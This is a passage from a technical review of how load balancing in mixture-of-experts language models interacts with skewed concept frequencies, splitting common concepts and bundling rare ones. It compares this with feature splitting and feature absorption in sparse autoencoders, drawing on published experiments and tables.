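Fixing the list of concepts beforehand avoids the circularity. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", from 27 datasets used to test image models. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in large training collections where both the image and the caption contained it. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies. Concept frequencies were strongly correlated between collections (0.63 to 0.97), even though the collections differed greatly in size and filtering.

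They did not fit an exponent, but counts in another paper, *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (2022), give a rough one. In a collection of about 12 million captioned images, the most common concept, "view", appeared 185,363 times, and the 10,000th most common, "candle holder", appeared 501 times. The ratio of 370 implies an average exponent of about 0.64. If frequency were proportional to 1/rank, the ratio would be 10,000. Two points cannot show the shape of the curve between them, because a flat top followed by a steeper fall would give the same average.

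These counts are the best evidence that some named concepts are more common than others, whether or not a network has learned them. However, the counts come from image captions, and the lists are mostly nouns and objects. A list for a language model would also need grammatical categories, languages, code and many other properties.

### How much steepness matters

The next table repeats the earlier calculation for five curves, each with 10,000 concepts and one concept per token. The middle three columns show how many concepts exceed an expert's equal share and so must be split.

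| Frequency proportional to | Most common concept | Too common, 8 of 256 experts active | Too common, 1 of 64 active | Too common, 1 of 10,000 active | Experts the most common needs, 1 of 10,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank^0.5 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 2,536 | 51 |
| 1/rank^0.75 | 2.7% | 0 | 2 | 1,775 | 274 |
| 1/(rank + 6.8) | 1.8% | 0 | 2 | 1,377 | 178 |
| 1/rank | 10.2% | 3 | 6 | 1,021 | 1,022 |
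| 1/rank^1.2 | 20.8% | 4 | 8 | 583 | 2,084 |

At an exponent of 0.5, the most common concept appears in about 0.5% of tokens, so no concept needs splitting in a layer with 64 experts. Splitting becomes unavoidable at 199 experts. With 10,000 experts, the most common concept needs about 50 of them, compared with more than 1,000 under 1/rank. However, more concepts need splitting in that layer, 2,536 instead of 1,021, because mid-ranked concepts are more common than under 1/rank.

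The offset matters as much as the exponent. With the exponent of 1 and offset of 6.8 that Ayonrinde reports for GPT-2-sized activations, the most common of 10,000 concepts would appear in 1.8% of tokens, compared with 10.2% with no offset. No concept would then have to be split in a layer with DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 8 active experts in 256 (3.1%). In layers like those of current models, whether concepts must be split depends on the frequencies of the few most common ones, but Ayonrinde's closest fit and the slopes from Michaud and colleagues both leave out the first hundred ranks.

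Bundling persists under a flatter frequency curve. At an exponent of 0.5 and with 64 experts, each of the 10,000 concepts is too rare to fill an expert on its own. Bundling is then at least 6.9 bits, compared with about 4.0 under 1/rank, but it is spread more evenly across experts. When concepts are packed by rank, the last expert holds about 310 of them, rather than the roughly 1,400 it holds under 1/rank.

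All of this assumes one concept per token. If tokens carry several, even a flat curve can force splitting. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, uses an exponent of 0.5 and has an average of 34 features active at once. If tokens carried 34 of the 10,000 concepts in the first row of the table, the most common concept would appear in about 17% of tokens. With 8 of 256 experts active, each expert's equal share is 3.1% of tokens, and about 30 concepts would exceed it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the exponent to build their data, so it is not another measurement.

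### How finely to divide concepts

Williams and colleagues measured how much the choice of unit changes the curve. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, they found an exponent of 0.78 for whole clauses and 0.98 for phrases of mixed length. For single words, most of the roughly 4,000 books they examined had exponents above 1. Longer units are more specific and repeat less often, which flattens the curve. But changing the unit does not always have a large effect. In *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015) grouped the forms of each word under its dictionary form, and frequencies still followed a power law over several orders of magnitude.

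Pooling different kinds of items can also change the frequency curve. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) shows that groups that each deviate strongly from Zipf's law can produce it when combined. So a curve for all the text in a training set may not hold within one language or one batch.

Very small changes to the list of concepts can remove forced splitting. Under 1/rank and with 64 experts, six of the 10,000 concepts are too common for one expert. Dividing the most common one into seven equal parts, the second into four, the third into three, and each of the other three into two turns the six concepts into 20 and lengthens the list to 10,014. No concept then exceeds an equal share. This makes the experts easier to understand only if the 20 parts are recognisable concepts rather than arbitrary slices.

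One can also use a coarser list of concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange features in hierarchies, such as golden retriever, dog, and animal. A token about a golden retriever carries all three concepts, so the broader ones are at least as common as the narrower ones. Whether any concept exceeds an expert's equal share of tokens therefore depends on how broad the concepts are. The right level for experts depends on which tokens benefit from the same computation, which a frequency curve doesn't measure.

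## What happens to experts when equal load is enforced?

From a list of concepts and their frequencies, researchers can calculate how much splitting and bundling equal loads require, but they need experiments to learn what trained routers do. The available experiments measure different things. Researchers have to count the experts that receive a concept's tokens to detect splitting, and check what an expert's tokens have in common to detect bundling. Most papers report perplexity, which measures neither, because a model may still predict text well when it divides one concept among ten experts or puts ten concepts in one expert.

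### Artificial data with known groups

The clearest test of splitting uses artificial data, where researchers know the true groups. Candocia and colleagues simulated data points that each belonged to one of six groups. For each point, they drew ten input numbers around the group's centre and computed an output from them with the group's own linear rule, plus noise. They then fitted 16 linear experts to 10,000 points, with 20 runs per setting, and counted a run as successful if the fitted model came within a small fixed distance of the true distribution. A strong penalty on uneven use sharply cut the success rate for both equal and unequal groups, while a weak penalty left it unchanged.

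The experiment used more experts than groups because each expert starts at a random data point, and with only six experts, some group often starts without one nearby. But the extra experts make this a test of splitting, not bundling, because all but one of the groups exceed an expert's equal share. The exception is one of the unequal groups, which has a frequency of one in a million and will almost never appear in a sample of 10,000 points.

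Success also fell with equal groups, which is surprising because splitting a group does not by itself make predictions worse. Two identical experts that each take half of a group's points predict exactly as well as one. If four of the six groups had three identical experts each and the other two had two each, the effective number of experts would be 15.4 out of 16, and the predictions would still be perfect. The remaining imbalance would add about 0.017 to the training objective at the highest weight tested, less than the error of 0.02 allowed in a successful run.

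Some solutions are both accurate and nearly balanced, but the penalty seems to make them harder to reach in training. One possible reason is that experts may start out unevenly spread, for example with five near one group and only one near another. To even out their use, some experts would have to move between groups, and Candocia and colleagues found in a separate test that experts could not cross wide gaps.

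They also tested how many experts a finished model needs by keeping only the experts with the largest learned weights and measuring the error again. Models trained without the penalty needed about six experts, while strongly balanced ones needed nearly all 16. One would expect this if each group were spread over several experts, but it does not show that each expert had learned a different part of its group. When all the weights are nearly equal, the six largest may belong to only three or four of the groups. The reduced model then fails on the other groups, even if the discarded experts were exact copies of one another.

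### When balance outweighs the correct grouping

A balancing loss also affects which groups share an expert. In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts*, Babkin and Bakhteev (2026) calculated how strong the loss has to be before a wrong grouping scores better than the correct one. They mixed equal numbers of images from CIFAR-100 (photographs of animals and objects) and SVHN (house numbers), sorted them into 30 clusters by visual similarity, and assigned each whole cluster to one of two experts. The correct grouping gave one expert the 19 clusters dominated by CIFAR-100 images and the other the 11 dominated by SVHN images.

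They trained experts on this split and on two splits of 15 to 15. The prediction loss per training image was 1.64 for the correct split and 1.90 for the better of the two even splits. The balancing loss, before weighting, was 1.07 for the correct split and 1 for the even ones. The correct split therefore has the lower total loss only when the balancing weight is below about 3.77. Above that, mixing photographs and house numbers in both experts gives a lower total loss.

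A weight of 3.77 is several hundred times the 0.01 that Fedus and colleagues chose for language models, but the imbalance here is mild, and both kinds of image are common. With two experts, if the smaller group has a share p of the data, giving it its own expert raises the balancing loss by (1 − 2p)². This increase approaches 1 as the group gets rarer, while the average benefit shrinks in proportion to p. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and having its own expert would reduce the loss on its items by 1 without changing the loss on other items. The average benefit is then 0.01 and the balancing loss rises by 0.96, so any weight above about 0.0104 favours bundling.

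Babkin and Bakhteev's figure of 3.77 depends on their balancing loss counting clusters. They point out that the conflict practically disappears if the loss counts images, because half of the images came from each source. The loss in a language model counts tokens, so the experiment illustrates how a crossover can arise but can't be used to estimate where it lies in such a model. Babkin and Bakhteev needed the balancing loss only for a simplified version of their search. The final version, which estimates each expert's error on every cluster separately, worked without it and did not collapse in any of five runs.

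Correct grouping improved accuracy modestly. When both experts had the same network design, accuracy was 61.7% if each source had its own expert and 58.7% if the researchers assigned clusters at random. When they replaced the fixed assignment with a trainable router, all the methods they compared reached about 63%.

In another of their tests, on forecasts for electricity demand, air quality, weather and tourism, the search recovered the four domains only slightly better than chance, although it had no balancing loss. In all five runs, its groupings scored at least as well on the search objective as the true domains did. A grouping that a person would recognise is therefore not always the one that helps prediction most, even when nothing forces experts to be used equally. (On new data, experts built separately for each true domain did forecast better, so the search objective may have missed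 part of the benefit.)

### One fixed expert per word

The hash layers that Roller and colleagues introduced in 2021 separate bundling from splitting because they always send a given vocabulary token to the same expert. In their main experiments, which used Reddit comments and a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens, they replaced one of the model's feed-forward networks with 64 experts. They compared several ways of assigning tokens with learned routers that pick one expert per token.

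| How the layer picks an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Fixed by token, balanced by frequency | 23.16 |
| Fixed by token, similar tokens spread out | 23.17 |
| Fixed by token, at random | 23.22 |
| Learned router, balancing weight 0.1 | 23.65 |
| Fixed by token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Fixed by the previous token | 24.16 |
| Learned router, no balancing | 24.80 |
| No experts (ordinary model) | 24.90 |
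| Fixed by position in the text | 25.07 |

The balanced assignment keeps each token type in one expert. Each expert gets 125 types on average, and these have nothing in common except that their frequencies add up to roughly an equal share. This assignment still had the lowest perplexity, so an expert can evidently handle unrelated words without making the model's predictions worse.

Roller and colleagues suggest that experts are most useful for fine distinctions, and that these arise mainly between similar words. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" go to different experts, each expert can learn what is particular to its word instead of using the same parameters for both. The tokens each expert receives seem to need some consistency, since assigning experts by position in the text was no better than having no experts. But receiving the same few words each time was enough, whether or not their meanings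 were related.

Uneven loads may still explain part of the poor result from grouping similar tokens. Random assignment also produced uneven loads, but the clustered loads may have been much more uneven. Roller and colleagues did not report a clustered assignment with equal loads, which would have settled the question. Deliberately spreading similar tokens across experts adds little evidence, because random assignment already separates most of them. The results therefore support the claim that grouping unrelated words need not hurt prediction, but they are weaker evidence that grouping similar words hurts it.

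Bundling may hurt performance when there are many more rare words. On Wikipedia articles with 16 experts and the 8,008-token vocabulary, the fixed assignment slightly outperformed a learned router, with a perplexity of 11.58 against 11.67. With a vocabulary of 267,739 words on the same text, it did worse than the router, with a perplexity of 32.32 against 31.76. Each expert then had about 16,700 words, most of them presumably rare. Roller and colleagues conclude that the assignment is easier to learn from with the smaller vocabulary. This is consistent with heavy bundling hurting performance, but they did not look inside the experts.

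With learned routers, perplexity fell from 24.80 with no balancing to 23.95 at a balancing weight of 0.01 and 23.65 at 0.1, and was 23.68 at 0.5. Perplexity measures only prediction, so the strongest setting may have split common concepts further with little harm to the model's predictions.

### More experts, more imbalance

Fixed assignments of tokens to experts become less balanced as experts are added and each equal share gets smaller. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* uses a version of hash routing in which the tokenizer numbers tokens roughly from most to least common, and the layer assigns them to experts in turn. With 64 experts, tokens 1, 65 and 129 share an expert. This spreads the common tokens more evenly than a random assignment, but any token that makes up more than an equal share of the text still overloads its expert.

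In the paper's training set-up, each expert could process up to twice its equal share of tokens, and any tokens beyond that skipped the layer. With eight experts, the limit is 25% of the tokens, and hardly any single token type is that common. With 512 experts, the limit is about 0.39%, so if a token type made up 4% of the text, up to nine tenths of its occurrences could skip the layer.

Splitting can also help a model predict text. In a comparison of models with up to 512 experts, a learned router with nearly equal loads had lower loss than hash routing at every model size. Unlike hash routing, a learned router can send the same word to different experts in different contexts, although the paper does not show that this caused the difference.

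This seems to contradict the result of Roller and colleagues, whose fixed assignment beat the learned router by 0.49 perplexity points with 64 experts and 0.63 with 128, after a tie with 16. Forced splitting could produce this trend, because equal shares shrink as experts are added. However, those experiments had only one mixture-of-experts layer. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* also found that hash routing did as well as the learned router, or better, when only one layer had experts. When Roller and colleagues put experts in five layers, the learned router did better, with a perplexity of 23.00 against 23.21. The growing lead is therefore weak evidence that splitting hurts prediction. Perplexity alone also cannot show whether either kind of router produced more understandable experts.

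### Balance over a few sequences or a whole batch

The most direct evidence of splitting in language models comes from research on which set of tokens the load must be equal over. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and each processor's portion, called a micro-batch, may hold only a few sequences. Many training frameworks calculate the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and average the results. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that a micro-batch often contains text from a single domain, such as code. The loss then pushes the router to spread code over all the experts.

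Suppose one of two processors holds only code and the other holds only recipes. A layer has two experts, and its router sends all code to the first and all recipes to the second. Each expert receives half of the tokens across both processors, so the balancing loss calculated over both has its lowest value, 1. But on each processor, one expert receives every token, so the loss calculated locally has its highest value, 2. To lower the local loss to 1, the router has to send half of the code and half of the recipes to each expert.

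Qiu and colleagues changed only how the shares in the loss are counted. Their processors exchange the number of tokens sent to each expert and calculate fᵢ from the combined counts. If the available processors cannot hold the whole batch at once, a running count collects the numbers over several steps. They tested this in three sizes of model, each with four active experts per token, out of 64 in the smallest model and 160 in the others. Wider balancing improved perplexity in every comparison:

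| Total parameters | Training tokens | Narrow balancing | Perplexity | Wide balancing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 sequences | 8.167 | 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 sequences | 7.347 | 512 sequences | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 sequences | 5.778 | 512 sequences | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 sequences | 5.862 | 128 sequences | 5.779 |

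They also recorded how often the router selected each expert in different domains. With narrow balancing, most experts had nearly the same frequency on English literature. The router selected a few experts somewhat more often on code and mathematics, but none for more than 15% of a domain's tokens. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts had frequencies above 20% on mathematics. An equal share would be 6.25% with four of 64 experts active and 2.5% with four of 160. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code.

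These frequencies show how a domain's tokens are split among experts, but not what else each expert handles. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the training text and one expert receives 20% of the mathematics tokens. That is 2% of all tokens, or about a third of the expert's load if the equal share is 6.25%. The other two thirds could come from one related domain or a dozen unrelated ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged specialisation mainly by selection frequencies and did not validate it more rigorously.

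Balancing over the whole batch could also have helped because counts over more tokens are less noisy. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the shares from a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. After 400 billion training tokens, perplexity was 7.383 with balancing over two sequences, 7.214 with the random sample and 7.198 with the whole batch. The random sample gave about 90% of the improvement without using more tokens, so nearly all of the benefit came from the variety of the text.

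Reducing the weight of the narrow loss improved perplexity much less than balancing over the whole batch. In the smallest model after 120 billion tokens, lowering the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 reduced perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and lowering it to 0.001 gave 8.159. Balancing over the whole batch at the original weight gave 8.038.

The router also seems to settle early. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching from balancing over two sequences to balancing over 512 after 10,000 steps gave a final perplexity of 7.283. This was only a little more than half the improvement from balancing over 512 throughout. Switching halfway through gave 7.322.

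Wide balancing allows temporary imbalance between processors, which slows training. In the largest model, each training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding back a narrow loss with 1% of the wide loss's weight reduced this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

The performance of Wang and colleagues' bias method depended even more on the number of sequences over which it balanced load. In the smallest model after 120 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 8.521 with four sequences to 8.080 with 512, close to the 8.038 of the ordinary loss. Differences in this number may explain part of the disagreement over which method is better.

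All of these models had a uniform usage target. The comparison shows that balancing loads within each micro-batch splits domains across experts, while balancing them over a varied batch leaves domains much more concentrated. How much more the splitting would decrease without a uniform target remains unknown from this comparison. A domain such as mathematics is also broader than most of the concepts in the earlier calculations, and selection frequencies for whole domains cannot show whether rare concepts within them share experts.

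### Measuring specialisation and equal use together

In experiments on eight languages, Falke and colleagues measured both what experts contain and how evenly the router uses them. They measured content by routing purity, calculated on tokens typical of one language, leaving out digits, names and the like. They measured evenness by utilisation, which adds up the experts' shares of the load but counts at most an equal share for each expert. With four experts and loads of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, utilisation is 25 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 55%. Equal loads give 100%.

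The researchers tested 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and number of sequences balanced together, on small models with a single mixture-of-experts layer and 270 million parameters. When the loss balanced each sequence separately, purity and utilisation traded off almost linearly as its strength was reduced. Balancing over more sequences allowed more of both. Models that scored high on both measures also tended to predict text best. With enough sequences, the choice between four balancing methods made little difference. The findings also held in a model with 9.6 billion parameters.

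In this set-up, high purity and equal loads together limit splitting, although purity alone does not measure it. Each language accounts for an eighth of all expert selections, and 32 pure experts with equal loads can match this only if every language has exactly four of them. The models that came close to the maximum on both measures must therefore have been close to this arrangement. They are the best evidence here that equal loads alone do not prevent specialisation, but they were trained on data in which each language was exactly the right size to fill four experts.

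If the languages had followed Zipf's law instead, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the most common would have made up 36.8% of the text and the least common 4.6%. Each expert's equal share is 12.5%, so the two most common languages together would have exceeded the share of four experts, leaving too little text in the other six languages to fill the remaining four. Running the same test on such a mixture would show how much equal loads reduce purity when frequencies are uneven.

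Falke and colleagues also found that specialisation can stop helping prediction. They limited how many tokens an expert could process locally, and as the limits tightened, the lowest loss shifted towards models with high utilisation and low purity. A batch of mostly German text overloads the German experts, and those experts do not process the tokens over the limit. A layer with hard local limits can therefore predict better if it divides German among many experts, even when German's share of the whole training set is exactly right for equal load.

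### Overlap between experts

Uneven frequencies may not be the only reason balanced experts come to resemble each other. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a feedback loop can also cause this when developers fine-tune a model for particular tasks. The balancing loss affects the experts' parameters indirectly, by changing which tokens reach them, and some tokens end up in experts that do not suit them. Those experts learn from more similar mixtures of tokens and become more alike. Because the experts then differ less, the router's scores become more uniform, which mixes the tokens further.

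They kept the balancing loss and added two others. The first penalises similarity in direction between the outputs of the experts selected for each token. The second encourages large differences in the scores the router gives an expert across tokens. Together, these losses reduced the overlap in the tokens assigned to different experts by up to 45% and left load balance about as good as before. Results on 11 benchmarks improved by up to 23.79% over models trained with the balancing loss alone.

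This kind of overlap, in which similar tokens go to several experts, is closer to splitting than to bundling. Guo and colleagues reduced it while keeping loads balanced, so equal loads do not make all of it necessary. Some of the overlap in ordinary balanced models may therefore be an avoidable result of how they are trained rather than a consequence of concept frequencies.

Guo and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that equal loads and distinct experts are compatible, since any set of tokens can be divided into two equal parts with no token in common. This is correct, but the division need not follow the boundaries between concepts. If 60% of the tokens carry one concept, any equal division puts some of those tokens in each half, so two experts can have no tokens in common and still share a concept.

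## Do sparse autoencoders split frequent concepts and miss rare ones?

Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct their inputs accurately from few active latents, usually with no target for how often each latent fires. If they still split common concepts among several latents, then something other than equal usage can also cause splitting.

### One latent becomes several

In 2023, researchers found an early example of feature splitting when they trained autoencoders of several sizes on a one-layer language model. The smallest autoencoder, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, which encodes data files as strings of letters and digits. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three for the same strings, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

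Of the three latents, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This difference matters for predicting text because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so after a token that is a single digit, the next one can't start with a digit. The third latent was puzzling at first, but it turned out to fire on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Each latent therefore covered a recognisable part of the concept. Other splits were less tidy, such as in technical writing, where some latents split while others merged as the dictionary grew.

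Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found similar splits in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. One autoencoder had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They do not consider this a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail can be useful.

### Latents with unexpected gaps

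Chanin and colleagues also found a more harmful effect, which they named feature absorption. One Gemma Scope latent seemed to represent tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the concept's tokens that it detects, and 1 is perfect.) But the latent did not fire on "short", and a latent for that word fired instead.

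They switched off the "short" latent to test whether it had taken over the information about the first letter. This hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed only the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, switching off what was left had no significant effect, so the narrow latent had been supplying the broad concept for this word. Someone who looked only at examples on which the "starts with S" latent fires would not notice that it misses this word.

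Chanin and colleagues showed why this happens using artificial data built from four features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents learned one latent for each. They then made the second feature appear only together with the first, as "short" appears only together with "starts with S". Ideally, both latents would fire on inputs with both features, but the second latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the first fired only on the 20% of inputs that had the first feature without the second. This solution reconstructed the data just as well with an average of 0.35 active latents per input instead of 0.40, so training favours it because it penalises activity.

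Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents and in wider dictionaries, so adding latents does not fix it. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent takes its place.

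Geometry may also limit what splitting can achieve. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs. In a standard autoencoder, a latent fires on all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. Requiring several latents to fire at once picks out a smaller region, but that region can't have holes or dents. If the inputs with a narrow concept surround some that have only the broader one, no number of latents combined this way can separate them exactly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can reduce polysemanticity but is not a universal solution.

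### Why common concepts get more latents

Training minimises the average reconstruction error over all tokens, so a latent is worth more the more often it helps. Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), over all concepts i

Here pᵢ is the frequency of concept i, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss remaining on the tokens that carry it. The nᵢ must add up to the dictionary size. The formula assumes that each latent serves only one concept and that the concepts' directions are at right angles. Absorption and superposition violate these assumptions.

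In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, so one latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second adds nothing. The best use of N latents is therefore to give one to each of the N most common concepts, which misses the rarer concepts but doesn't split any.

Splitting becomes worthwhile when a concept varies in ways that one latent can't capture. Suppose that three concepts are present in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tokens. With no latents, the error on each concept's tokens is 1, and every latent devoted to a concept halves what remains. The first latent for the most common concept saves 0.05 per token on average (10% × 0.5), and the second saves 0.025 (10% × 0.25). The first latent for the rarest concept saves only 0.0005 (0.1% × 0.5), a fiftieth as much as the second latent for the common one. The best allocation for dictionaries of different sizes is then:

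| Latents in the dictionary | For the 10% concept | For the 1% concept | For the 0.1% concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Three latents would be enough to represent each concept once, but the rarest concept gets its first latent only when the most common already has seven. The example assumes that all three concepts are equally strong. Reconstruction error is squared, so a concept whose vector is ten times as long would produce 100 times the error, which could make up for being 100 times rarer.

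Michaud and colleagues also analyzed the case where the loss on a concept falls as a power of the number of latents, n^−β. At the best allocation, adding one more latent to any concept reduces the total loss by the same amount, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). When β is small, each extra latent reduces the loss only slightly, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added. In artificial data, they measured a β of about 0.05 for concepts shaped like hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. At that value, a concept that is 100 times as common as another gets about 80 times as many latents. They also simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which the most common concept had a slowly falling loss curve and every other concept needed just one latent. The best allocation covered only about 3 million concepts.

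It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this. In the model, common concepts take over the dictionary only if frequency falls with an exponent above 1 + β. The slopes that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope, 0.57 and 0.74, are too shallow for that if firing rates equal concept frequencies. (They read the slopes as the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, but in their formula the slope is the whole exponent.) However, heavy splitting would itself flatten the curve, so the shallow slopes do not rule out such a takeover.

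Two of their other results also count against an extreme outcome. When the artificial concepts also varied in strength, which is probably more realistic, extra latents stopped helping beyond about two per dimension. If hundreds of latents were devoted to one concept, many should point in nearly the same direction, but few latents in Gemma Scope did.

### Rare concepts and dictionary size

In 2024, researchers trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They then looked for latents that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, checking 100 to 200 names in each category. Elements that appeared frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely had none. Larger autoencoders had latents for rarer concepts.

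The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was similar across categories, at slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that ever fired. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents fired, so this threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents that fire to have the same chance.

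The larger dictionaries also split concepts that already had a latent in the smaller ones. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one two, and the largest eleven. Yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, although the model could list every borough. This matches the example above, where common concepts get more latents before rare ones get their first.

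The evidence is correlational, and the frequencies are rough. The researchers counted names by searching the text, so the count for the element lead included other uses of the word. They also trained the autoencoders and the model on similar text, so it is hard to tell whether the autoencoders' training data or the model's mattered. An autoencoder may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

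### Tests with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 features. When the features differed in frequency, all four designs captured only the most common ones, even though each autoencoder had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature to have its own.

But the test was very hard, because it packed the 3,200 features into vectors of only 100 numbers. Frequency was clearly not the only obstacle, since three of the four designs recovered almost none of the features even when frequencies were constant. Those three still explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the data.

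SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is larger and somewhat more realistic. Its 16,384 features are stored in vectors of 768 numbers and range in frequency from 40% down to 0.05%. About two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies. The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, so at least three-quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. The number is this low because real autoencoders are also thought to have fewer latents than the model has features.

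One would expect the missing features to be the rarest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that autoencoders of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, and the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' model predicts the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise note that very rare features are hard to learn and that very common ones dominate the error, but they do not report how recovery varies with frequency. They grade each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best, so their average score leaves out features that no latent matches.

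Having a latent for a feature does not guarantee accurate detection. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the vectors.

The best detector, the Matryoshka autoencoder, was poor at reconstruction. Its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the data on their own, as well as together with the rest, which encourages the early latents to learn general concepts. Its success suggests that part of the problem is the training objective, since lower reconstruction error did not come with better latents.

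A narrow dictionary can also reduce its error by mixing features that often occur together into one latent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened these correlations, most autoencoders explained more of the variance but detected individual features slightly less well. A rare concept may therefore be partly represented in the latent of a more common one, a form of bundling.

### How far the comparison with experts goes

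Sparse autoencoders and balanced expert layers both tend to give common concepts more units, but for different reasons. A balanced layer must split a very common concept across experts to keep their loads equal, even if one expert could handle it perfectly. An autoencoder can represent the same concept with a single latent that fires as often as the concept occurs. Training favors splitting the concept only if this lowers the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty.

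Most sparse autoencoders do not constrain how often each latent fires, though a few designs set usage quotas. Without quotas, the firing rates end up very uneven, as Ayonrinde's Zipf-like curves showed. Developers often add a loss that revives latents that have stopped firing, but this loss does not push all latents towards the same rate.

Feature splitting is therefore an analogy for what may happen to experts, not evidence that load balancing causes splitting. A language model's prediction loss is also an average over tokens, so a second expert for a common concept could reduce the loss more than a first expert for a rare one. Some splitting might then remain even if developers dropped the uniform target, which complicates the main argument.

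The systems differ more in how they treat rare concepts. An expert layer usually has to send every token to some expert, so a rare concept shares an expert with other concepts. An autoencoder can leave the concept out, which adds only a small reconstruction error. Interpretability researchers may find a missing concept harder to notice than a shared expert. They can see that an expert's tokens are mixed by examining them, but a list of latents doesn't show which concepts are absent.

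### Autoencoders made of experts

Some autoencoders do have a uniform usage target. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided one large autoencoder into several smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each activation vector to a single expert, and only that expert's latents can fire. The other experts do not run, which saves computation. To spread the vectors evenly across experts, the training objective includes the same balancing loss that Fedus and colleagues used for language models.

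Mudide and colleagues tested the design mainly on GPT-2 small. With the same total number of latents, 24,576, it reconstructed activations slightly worse than an ordinary autoencoder. Duplicate latents seem to explain part of the gap. They counted a latent as a strict duplicate if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of another latent, where 1 means the same direction. Ordinary autoencoders had almost no strict duplicates, while 5% to 10% of the latents in the Switch versions were strict duplicates. They estimate that these waste up to about 10% of the dictionary's capacity. The actual share wasted depends on how many copies each latent has. If 10% of the latents form pairs, only 5% are redundant, but if they form groups of 16, more than 9% are.

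The duplicates arise because concepts occur together. Suppose one expert has latents for cooking, another has latents for law, and both kinds of text contain dates. When the router picks the cooking expert, the law expert's latent for dates can't fire, so each expert needs its own. To avoid all duplication, the router would have to sort concepts into groups so that concepts from different groups never occur together, and Mudide and colleagues point out that no such division exists.

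A common concept is likely to occur alongside concepts from more experts, so it should need more copies. Mudide and colleagues asked a language model to predict from a short description whether a latent would fire on a piece of text. Compared with ordinary autoencoders with the same number of latents, Switch autoencoders led to more accurate predictions on texts where the latent fired but less accurate ones on texts where it did not. They interpret this as a bias towards duplicating frequent features, which may be easier to detect but also cause more false alarms. This evidence is indirect because they did not report how often the duplicated latents fired.

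These duplicates are a clear case of splitting, because each copy handles only some of the concept's tokens. Unlike the base64 latents, the copies point in almost the same direction and need not stand for narrower concepts. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of equal loads. Even if the router used its experts unevenly, a concept would still need a copy in every expert that received its tokens. Mudide and colleagues varied the weight of the balancing loss from 0.001 to 100 and found that it had little effect on reconstruction error, but they did not report whether the number of duplicates changed.

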